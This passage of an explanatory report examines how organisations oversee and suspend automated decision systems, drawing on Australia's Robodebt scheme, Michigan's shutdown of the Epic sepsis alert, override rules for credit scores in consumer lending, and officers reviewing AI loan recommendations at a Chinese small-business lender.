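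Answering the letter didn't always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct for the year, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

For years before Robodebt, DHS compared tax and benefit records, and compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide exact pay records. Robodebt shifted this work to the recipients. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told its officers to send people back to the website.

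From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of cases its officers used to review in a year. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. At that rate, the software would average the incomes of about 12,000 people a week who had not made contact. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those whose cases the online system had handled.

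### Who objected, and to whom

Plenty of people saw the problem, some of them before the programme began.

| When | Who objected | To whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy | Their own department | The proposal that reached Cabinet didn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities | The Minister for Human Services | Ministers defended the programme in the media |
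| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink worker | Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS | Averaging continued |
| While the programme ran | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | DHS | DHS corrected the debts in question and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | DSS, which had asked for advice | The advice stayed in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers | DHS | The government stopped relying on averaging alone |

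In January 2017 Campbell told staff by email that there had been "no changes to how we assess income or calculate and recover debt". According to The Canberra Times, Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Taylor as describing "a very dramatic change" over the previous 18 months. The Northern Daily Leader reports that the royal commission found Campbell uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them. Taylor had raised her concern at the highest level of the department, but she had no power to stop any batch of letters.

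DHS paused the online system that January while it dealt with problems people had using it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was then examining the programme, including whether it was lawful. DSS gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion along with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules matched the law, and DHS restarted the system.

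The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015.

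The restart did more damage than the original launch. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission says that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, and cites 681,292 reviews under the version of the programme that began then. Services Australia, which succeeded DHS, lists four names for the programme, which kept using averaging even as its names and letters changed.

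### How correcting single debts kept the programme going

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove that someone had been overpaid. In each case, DHS obtained other evidence as the tribunal directed but otherwise ignored the ruling. DHS disagreed with these decisions and should have referred them to DSS to consider an appeal, but an appeal might have produced a more authoritative ruling against averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so a successful challenge did little to help other people disputing their debts.

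The tribunal acted as a reviewer with ample competence, time and independence, and it had full authority over individual outputs. Its overrides worked for the people who obtained them.

DHS used the same approach when Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't establish what she owed. DHS could either defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt from other evidence and hope that the case would end. It reduced the debt to zero. An organisation can therefore use overrides to keep a faulty rule in place, because a person whose own case has been corrected has less reason, and perhaps no legal standing, to challenge the rule.

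But the lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not support a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. This led the government to settle a second court case, Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Clayton Utz had reached a similar conclusion 15 months earlier, but DHS now faced a court ruling on averaging itself, which it couldn't confine to one person.

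In 2020 the government decided to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel their remaining debts. It wiped out A$1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action that year, which included A$112 million in compensation (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*). After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A court approved that settlement in June 2026, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax (AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The financial loss was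 the smaller part of the harm, because the inquiry also linked the programme to at least three suicides.

### How nurses' complaints stopped a sepsis alert

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic supplies to many US hospitals. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and Michigan's inpatient wards received an alert when a score was 6 or higher (University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

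The hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that nurses had complained of too many alerts. The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They attribute the false alerts to *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A fever in hospital had been a fairly good sign of bacterial infection before the pandemic, but now many patients had a fever from a virus.

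The route from the nurses to people who could suspend the model was short. Nurses noticed that the sepsis alerts didn't fit their patients and reported it, and the committee that received the report could turn the model off. The committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, is a doctor who studies such models.

Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

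| Week after the first COVID-19 patient | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If only patients without alerts had left, the 953 daily alerts recorded three weeks before the first case would have equalled 14% of the 6,634 patients in week three. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from a 43% increase in alerts. Wong and colleagues didn't check whether the additional alerts were wrong, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. The claim that the alerts were spurious therefore rests mainly on the judgement of the clinicians and the committee. Singh is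 also an author of both papers, so there is no outside account of how well the process worked.

The committee had good reason to act even if some of the extra alerts were correct. Each alert took up a nurse's time during the worst weeks of the pandemic, and Wong and colleagues point out that the usual response to a sepsis alert is designed for bacterial sepsis.

Michigan also had an easier decision than DHS. A nurse can check an alert against the patient's condition within minutes, whereas a false debt is discovered only if someone finds old payslips. The hospital gave up no promised savings when it switched off the alerts, and its staff kept looking for sepsis as before. Even a hospital with a good committee might have struggled to stop a system that its budget depended on.

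### What a power to suspend consists of

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a stop function, and Article 26(5) obliges deployers to suspend dangerous systems. An organisation still has to work out how a reviewer's doubt leads to a decision to stop or suspend a system.

Whoever can suspend a system needs a record of all overrides and the reasons for them. The Department of Human Services could treat every tribunal ruling on Robodebt as a one-off partly because nobody had to collect them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues, bringing them to senior officials and publishing the important ones. It also wanted managers to have a process for reviewing and responding to feedback from frontline staff. The record should also include complaints and successful appeals, since in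 a programme like Robodebt the people affected find most of the errors.

Somebody then has to read the record and be able to act on it. At DHS, the people with the power to stop averaging were also responsible for delivering the savings from it. Michigan gave the decision to a committee, and a bank could give it to a risk committee that doesn't answer to the head of lending. The royal commission recommended a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions across government, but the recommendation doesn't include a power to suspend systems. Without that power, the body could end up like the Ombudsman, who could only investigate and report.

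A deadline makes it harder to do nothing. After the Clayton Utz advice was left in draft, the royal commission recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. Had that rule applied in August 2018, DSS would have had to do one or the other by November, a year before averaging ended. A suspension committee could have a similar deadline, set in days rather than months. Finlayson and colleagues add that people who report a concern should be told that it has been noted and, where appropriate, acted on.

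Stopping a system is much easier if the organisation has another way to do the work. To fall back on manual review, DHS didn't have to check every discrepancy it had identified. Its officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from the three financial years involved, and the royal commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. Checking all 866,857 discrepancies from those years would have taken officers 43 years at 20,000 reviews a year.

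A bank can't shrink its workload like this, because every applicant needs an answer. The imaginary bank with 600 red lights a day has four analysts and would need 17 to spend ten minutes on each case. Unless it has arranged to borrow staff or let applicants wait, its committee will hesitate to suspend the model, however strong the evidence against it.

### When to switch it back on

The 2017 pause failed because DHS restarted the programme after working on the website and letters, when the main charge against the programme was that averaging produced false debts. A useful rule for restarting would require evidence that the problem that led to the suspension is gone. DHS could have run averaging on a few hundred old files in which officers had obtained real pay records, and counted how often it found a debt that didn't exist. DHS also relied on a report to which its own employees had contributed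 substantially. Someone outside the team that runs the system should do the test and see all the evidence, including legal advice unwelcome to the team.

A hospital could run a sepsis model for a few weeks without showing its scores to nurses. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for introducing a model in a new setting, and a hospital full of COVID-19 patients is arguably a new setting.

Organisations can also write down the passing score in advance. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on controlling changes to medical AI, does this for a sepsis model. Its rules reject a version that detects less than 65% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set, and send a version to clinicians for review if it detects less than 66% or correctly clears less than 60% of patients without sepsis. A separate alarm goes off when incoming data differ too much from earlier data. The demonstration used a public dataset, so it shows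 that the rules can be automated but not that they protect patients. The one-point gap between the two detection thresholds also looks too narrow, because it would amount to only three patients if 300 in the test set had sepsis.

### How many overrides should trigger a review

Suppose a bank's analysts review 200 red lights a week and usually override 3% of them, or six. Some weeks will have more by chance. If the cases are independent of each other, the chance of at least *k* overrides is

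P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(200, i) · 0.03ⁱ · 0.97²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 200,

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of 200.

| Overrides in 200 cases | Chance of at least this many at the usual rate | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 4.2 |
| 11 | 4.0% | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| 13 | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.06 |

Thirteen overrides in a week would be surprising at the usual rate of 3%. If the true rate doubled to 6%, a threshold of 13 would have a 42% chance of triggering a review in any given week and an 89% chance of triggering at least one within four weeks. Split among ten analysts, 13 overrides come to one or two each, so none of them would notice anything odd.

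When the threshold is reached, somebody should read the files, and only what they find should lead to a suspension. Reading 13 files at ten minutes each takes about two hours. That is short enough for the bank to tolerate a few false alarms, so it might as well set the threshold at 11 and catch real problems sooner.

The usual rate at which staff dismiss alerts differs greatly between systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports about six false alerts for every true one, so staff who dismissed 85% of that model's alerts would be doing their job. A hospital has to measure its own baseline before it can tell whether a dismissal rate is unusual.

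A count of overrides also misses some serious faults. If early retirees with severance pay make up 1% of cases, overriding every one adds two a week to the usual six, and the total will rarely reach 11. The bank could catch this by also counting the reasons for overrides and starting a review when, say, three analysts give the same reason within a month. Frightened or hurried reviewers are a worse problem. The Polish job centre staff who changed answers in the questionnaire left no overrides to count, and a bank that penalises overrides might record six a week while its model fails. So the bank should also track measures that don't depend on reviewers, such as the share of applicants who get a red light. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 15% by the second week, before Michigan switched its alerts off.

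Some objections should start a review without having to meet a threshold. If a tribunal rules that averaging cannot prove a debt, that one ruling is enough, because it applies to every averaged debt.

### When stopping the system is the mistake

A committee that suspends a good system can do harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%) across 18 studies that measured deaths. If 15% of sepsis patients die without alerts and the alerts account for the whole difference, a hospital with 40 sepsis patients a month would lose about one more patient for each month it wrongly kept the alerts off.

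That is probably an upper estimate, because hospitals that introduce an alert often improve their sepsis treatment in other ways at the same time. The studies also cover many different systems in emergency departments. Wong and colleagues, writing before the meta-analysis, thought early warning systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably.

The Epic model that Michigan switched off seems to have been much less valuable. When researchers tested it on the hospital's patients from 2018 and 2019, only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and added little to what clinicians had already noticed (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). In a later test that used only data from before patients had received any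 treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). Epic objected that Michigan had set its alert threshold low, which produces more false alarms, and pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Most of this evidence appeared after April 2020, so the committee had to decide without it.

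Wrongly pausing Robodebt would have done far less harm than wrongly letting it run. Had the programme been sound, a three-month delay would have postponed at most about A$85 million of the A$1.7 billion in savings. DHS could have collected genuine debts later, but the people it wrongly billed couldn't get those months back. How much evidence is needed to suspend a system should therefore depend on what the system does. If a week of wrongful debts does nine times as much harm as a week's delay in collecting real ones, DHS should stop once it thinks the chance of a serious fault exceeds 10%. For a good sepsis alert, the ratio could easily be reversed, and then the committee should keep the alert running until it is about 90% sure there is a serious fault.

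A committee that can only turn a model on or off will tend to wait too long before suspending it. A narrower step is often possible first, such as sending all early retirees to an analyst while the model handles everyone else, or, in breast screening, recalibrating the system during use. The effect of COVID-19 on alerts varied more among the smaller hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, so switching the model off everywhere because of Michigan's experience might have been wrong for some of them. The Australian minister's announcement in 2019 was also a partial suspension, because DHS could still compare tax and benefit records but needed other evidence before it sent anyone a bill.

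## Overriding credit scores in consumer lending

Consumer lenders have long had rules on who may overrule a credit score, how often and for what reasons. These rules limit a loan officer's authority and determine how much trouble an officer takes on by disagreeing with the score.

### Low-side and high-side overrides

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender chooses a cut-off, approves most applicants above it and refuses most below it. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, 2009) estimate that scoring raised a large car lender's profit by about $1,000 a loan. About half came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering safer ones more generous loans.

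A *low-side override* approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* refuses one who scored above it. If the German bank had used a score, the couple waiting for a pension would have needed a low-side override. The adviser who wanted to turn down a sound business customer because another firm in the sector had once defaulted would have needed a high-side override.

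The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, recommends measuring the two separately:

low-side rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

high-side rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

An override rate depends on which applicants are in the denominator. If 400 of 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off and officers approve 40 of them, the low-side override rate is 10% of applicants below the cut-off, although only 4% of all applicants got such an override.

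Some lenders have a grey zone instead of a single cut-off, much like the yellow light at the German banks. For example, an analyst might decide every application scoring from 190 to 210, and the lender might count none of those decisions as overrides. The OCC thought this inappropriate and wanted lenders to count overrides using the top of the zone, here 210, as the cut-off. Otherwise a lender could lower its reported override rate by widening the zone.

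Overrides can also change the terms of a loan. An officer who charges a borrower less interest than the algorithm set also makes a low-side override, under the definition in Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023).

### Who may override, and how often

The current US handbook for bank examiners, the OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), describes several ways to assign the power to approve a loan. A single officer decides quickly and is clearly accountable. A committee shares knowledge but is slower, and no one person is accountable for the result. Many banks require more senior approval for larger loans and exceptions to policy. The OCC doesn't prefer any of these approaches, but notes that a second approver whose main goal is credit quality can make decisions more objective.

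Officers also record a reason for each override, usually as a code. The 1997 bulletin distinguishes three kinds of reason:

- *Policy*: management has made a special rule for certain applications.
- *Informational*: the officer knows something the score leaves out, such as large deposits at the bank.
- *Intuitive*: the officer has a gut feeling.

With codes, a lender can compare default rates for different types of override. If 6% of loans approved through informational overrides default and 15% of those approved through intuitive ones do, it can stop the intuitive overrides and keep allowing the others. The bulletin also called for banks to set maximum override rates, partly so that a rising rate would alert them to something important the model was missing, but it gave no universal maximum. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, mentions talk of a 10% guideline among examiners but notes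 that the examination procedures contain no such figure.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the bulletin on 17 April 2026, along with the main US guidance on model risk. The 2026 handbook keeps some of the bulletin's ideas under the name *exceptions*. It describes banks that limit exceptions by type and track them by loan officer, and recommends comparing how loans with and without exceptions perform. Examiners should not criticise a loan merely because it is an exception. They should look into a very high number of exceptions, but also into a complete absence of them, since a policy with no exceptions may be too vague to restrict anyone.

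However, the handbook defines an underwriting exception as a loan *approved* outside the bank's standards. That covers low-side overrides but not high-side ones, so a bank could follow the handbook closely without counting the people it refused despite good scores. An older OCC booklet, *Retail Lending* (2021), partly fills this gap, since under it examiners are asked to check that manual credit decisions have controls against discrimination. The booklet isn't on the list, in the OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026), of documents that the new handbook replaced, and it is quoted as current in the handbook.

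### Challenging the model

None of these rules lets an officer change the score itself. US regulators have a separate term, *effective challenge*, for expert criticism that can lead to changes in a model. Their 2011 guidance said effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A bank could strengthen the incentives by separating the people who test a model from those who build it, and by not paying the testers in ways that discourage criticism. Competence meant the technical skill to find faults, and influence meant the ability to get them fixed.

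The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third regulator, replaced that text. Effective challenge now requires "appropriate expertise", enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The competence and influence criteria are almost unchanged, but independence has replaced incentives. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance omits the detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. It still mentions misaligned incentives between developers and testers, but only as an example of a conflict of interest.

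The new guidance is also weaker in effect. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and under it regulators won't criticise a bank for not complying, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes software that applies fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it probably wouldn't cover the German traffic light.

Challenging a model and overriding a score require different people. A loan officer who overrides a score needs to understand household finances, while a tester needs statistics to show that the model confuses early retirement with unemployment. The tester usually has no authority over individual loans, and the officer has none over the model. Reason codes can connect their work. For example, thirty overrides marked "severance pay" give the tester a sample to examine. The 2026 guidance welcomes feedback from people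 who use a model but leaves effective challenge to "objective experts", so an officer's doubts become part of that challenge only if one of those experts takes them up.

### Discrimination and favours

The best argument for tightly limiting overrides is that officers may use them to favour some people over others. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, marital status and several other characteristics. If a lender relies on the score alone, applicants get different outcomes only when they differ in creditworthiness as the lender measures it, so the difference is not unequal treatment. Once officers can override the score, two people with the same score can get different decisions.

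The 1997 bulletin describes how examiners checked overrides for racial discrimination. They could take a white applicant whom an officer had approved at a score of 190 and compare the file with those of refused Black applicants with similar scores, to see whether the refused applicants were as well qualified. They could also start with a Black applicant whom the bank had refused despite a passing score, and look for white applicants it had approved with similar scores. Although the bulletin is no longer in effect, the Act still is, so a lender has good reason to run both comparisons on its own files.

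*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites a study in which most lender overrides were either no better than random or systematically favoured already advantaged groups. On that evidence, a lender shouldn't assume that a person will correct a model's unfairness. However, a field study of business loans found that human discretion improved somewhat on machine recommendations.

### Two million car-loan applications

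In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report the largest test described here of human against machine judgement in consumer lending. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013 while keeping its human underwriters. It randomly assigned half of about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships to the machine and the other half to people. About 140,000 of the applications became loans.

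The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1% of the money invested, 2.7 percentage points more than the 26.4% earned by the human underwriters' loans. Its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the profit on loans that were still running, but the machine's profit advantage was nearly the same, 2.5 points, among the roughly 19,000 loans whose original term had ended.

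Interest averaged nearly 19% a year, and the machine's rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher than the humans'. The lender did better with the machine, but part of the difference came from borrowers' higher interest payments.

One proposed reason is a conflict of interest. The lender bid against others for each loan, so an underwriter who wanted to win had reason to offer a low interest rate. When a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher rate. Human underwriters' loans clustered just below that threshold. Compared with the machine's loans in the same range, they went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

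This supports limits on pricing discretion but also shows a weakness of limits that start at a fixed threshold. The lender controlled exceptions above 125%, and much of the trouble appeared just below that level.

The other proposed reason is that people struggle with complicated cases. Humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As defaults became harder to predict, profit on the loans humans underwrote fell behind, while profit on the machine's loans stayed fairly steady. This weakens the case for the common plan of letting software handle easy cases and sending hard ones to a person.

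But the experiment compared people working alone with a machine working alone, so it didn't test an officer who sees a score and sometimes overrules it. The underwriters judged applications that dealers had sent in, so they probably had little of the soft information that makes a good override possible. They also followed cruder instructions than the machine. According to Jansen and colleagues, the lender's guidelines sorted borrowers into risk tiers, while the machine put the same kinds of facts into an equation estimated from past loans. Some of the humans' disadvantage may therefore come from the tiers.

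The model's advantage may also depend on stable conditions, because a model trained on past loans can become less accurate after a sudden shock such as the pandemic. That might help explain why some lenders still leave most decisions to people despite automation's advantages, a puzzle Khoei raises in a paper on automated underwriting.

### Forty overrides in a thousand applications

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, of which 600 score above the cut-off and 400 below. Officers approve 40 people from below, a low-side rate of 10%, and refuse 30 from above, a high-side rate of 5%. Two years later the lender checks who has defaulted. (All the figures are invented.)

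| Group | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-side overrides | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Accounts just above the cut-off | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| What the score predicted for the 40 overrides | 40 | 6.4 | 16% |

The officers seem to have chosen well, since 10% of their overrides defaulted, while people with these scores were expected to default 16% of the time. A manager who compares only the first two rows may miss this and conclude that the overrides made the portfolio worse. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $8,000, the lender breaks even at a default rate of about 11%. The 40 overrides then earned $36,000 and lost $32,000, so the lender is slightly better off.

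Forty loans are too few to show whether the officers chose well. If the overrides were as safe as the accounts just above the cut-off, there would be about a 40% chance of four or more defaults. If the officers had picked at random, there would be about a 21% chance of four or fewer. With 40 defaults in 400 overrides, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 13%. That would rule out random selection, though the overrides might still be as safe as the accounts just above the cut-off. Collecting that many results would be slow, because a borrower's quality can take up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, according to the 1997 bulletin.

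### What a cap on the override rate does

Suppose the lender caps low-side overrides at 5%, or 20 of the 400 applicants below the cut-off. If officers stop overriding the score when they reach the cap, the lender loses about half of its overrides regardless of merit, turning away 18 borrowers who would have repaid and two who would have defaulted. At the profits above, it gives up $2,000.

A cap on overrides helps only if the overrides it prevents are worse than the ones it allows. Officers could achieve that by saving their overrides for the strongest cases, but applications arrive one at a time. The couple with the severance agreement might apply on the last day of the month, after the officer has used up the quota on weaker cases.

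A strict cap on overrides may also lead loan officers to use their discretion in ways that aren't recorded. The 1997 bulletin warns that staff can describe an applicant's credit information subjectively before they enter it for scoring, or help one applicant improve an application but not another. Polish job centre staff did something similar when they chose answers that produced the profile they wanted. When a loan officer does this, no override is recorded, so the lender can't count the decision or compare its results by race or sex.

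It seems better for a high override rate to trigger a review of the files than a ban on further overrides. The lender can then restrict overrides by officers, or under reason codes, whose loans perform badly. This works for low-side overrides, which approve applicants who scored below the cutoff, because the lender can see whether each loan is repaid.

Refusals leave no such evidence, whether for the 30 people refused above the cut-off or the 360 refused below it. An officer who wants a clean record will therefore approve too few people below the cut-off and refuse too many above it, and a cap on low-side overrides adds to the pressure to refuse.

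Some of the 360 may well be good borrowers. *Credit Scores* (2024), a study of US consumers, finds that 22% of people with subprime scores default about as often as people in the next category up. If the same held here, about 79 of the 360 would be safer than their scores suggest. But officers can help only if they can identify those borrowers, and a better model might do that more cheaply. The study's model gave a defaulter a worse rating than a non-defaulter about 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for the conventional score.

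A lender could investigate high-side overrides by checking with a credit bureau whether the people it refused later repaid loans elsewhere, although those loans may have had different terms. It could also approve a random ten of the 30 applicants whom officers wanted to refuse, and track their repayments for two years. Some of the ten would probably default, and the lender would have to accept those losses to learn whether its officers are turning away good customers.

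## Overriding AI recommendations in small-business lending

Many consumer lenders limit how often staff may overrule a credit score. A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang instead lets its loan officers make the final decision on every application. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the company's AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

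### From experts to automation and back

From 2016 to 2020, loan officers made the company's lending decisions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made all of them. The company then hired experienced officers from other financial institutions to decide whether to follow the AI's recommendations, for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset the risk of lending to riskier borrowers by charging them more. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably mattered more.

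An application now goes through four steps:

1. A customer officer, who deals with applicants, helps the business owner apply and collects financial statements.
2. The AI combines these with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry. It recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusal.
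3. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online, typically for about 30 minutes.
4. The loan officer makes the final decision, sets the terms, and records the reasons and any new information from the meeting.

These officers have most of what a reviewer needs to disagree with an AI recommendation. They can question the applicant, they can override the recommendation without anyone's permission, and they have about ten times as long per case as the analysts at the hypothetical bank with 600 red lights a day. Random assignment keeps them from choosing easy applications or ones from friends, and it makes their results easier to compare.

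### Larger, cheaper and longer loans

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount approved | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' loans earned an average of CNY 1,044 more than they would have on the AI's terms, a gain of about 9%. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. Even after Chen and colleagues capped the extremes, the results ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the amount borrowed to a gain of 11.4%.

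Because the results are so uneven, the lender would like to know in advance which changes will help. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments and the company's records to test twelve possible signs. The table gives the difference in the officer's contribution to profit between loans with each sign and loans without it, in yuan per CNY 100,000 borrowed. It splits the year at 1 July, when the company changed how it evaluated officers. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

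| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Whole year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +366 | (+263) | +479 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +215 | (+22) | +466 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +460 | (+204) | +787 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +219 | +267 | (+154) |
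| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −998 | −1,569 | (−306) |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 13% | −596 | −884 | (−203) |
| Officer was behind on approvals that day | 41% | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −233 | (−1) | −603 |
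| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −385 | (−221) | −846 |

The first five rows concern soft information. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation that was now finished. A model given only the rising debt might well refuse the second borrower, as the German bank's rules would have refused the couple waiting for a pension.

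Officers choose what to write, however, and an officer who has decided to approve a loan has reason to write down whatever supports it. Comparing loans by whether the officer and borrower come from the same province is less open to this problem, because officers don't choose their applicants. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower profit on same-province loans as favouritism. If a shared background mainly helped officers learn more about the borrower, it should have raised profits.

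Approval targets work against careful review more publicly. A large screen in the company's meeting room shows in real time how many loans each officer has approved. An officer counts as behind in the table if they have approved fewer loans since the morning than the median officer had by the same time in the previous week. This pressure affected 41% of loans, so it probably cost the lender far more in total than favouritism, which did more damage per loan but affected only 5%.

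### Officers and hard data

The largest loss came in cases where the borrower also owed money to other lenders. These cases involve many interacting figures, which the AI should handle well, and the officers' dashboard tags them. Chen and colleagues treat the loss as a sign of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. One officer explained that after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model".

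*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) helps explain why officers struggle with these borrowers. It uses more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese small-business lender, whose officers worked without a scoring model between 2011 and 2015. They saw each applicant's details and accounts, could phone for more information, and mainly decided how much to lend. Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then used the rest to test a rule that gave larger loans to borrowers with lower predicted risk. The rule would have raised the lender's profit on those loans by at least 38%.

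In the model, 147 variables strongly predicted repayment, while each officer's decisions depended on only 25 to 56. Officers mostly weighed each fact separately, whereas the model could account for how facts combine, such as when a debt is harmless for one kind of business but dangerous for another.

Officers also overreacted to strikingly bad figures in borrowers' accounts and gave those borrowers loans that were too small. Such a figure appeared in the accounts of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't, so it predicts default only weakly. If 10% of all borrowers default, about 16% of those with such a figure do.

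The same figures made officers more likely to look for soft information, presumably by phoning to ask what had happened. It therefore makes sense to interview the borrower about an alarming figure rather than base the decision on it. In Zhejiang, officers who explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow added value, which fits Liu's finding well.

The other sign of algorithm aversion is less convincing. An officer who asks for a bank statement that the AI has already processed may distrust the AI, but may also be checking a suspicious entry, as a careful reviewer should. The effect was no longer statistically significant when Chen and colleagues tested all twelve features together.

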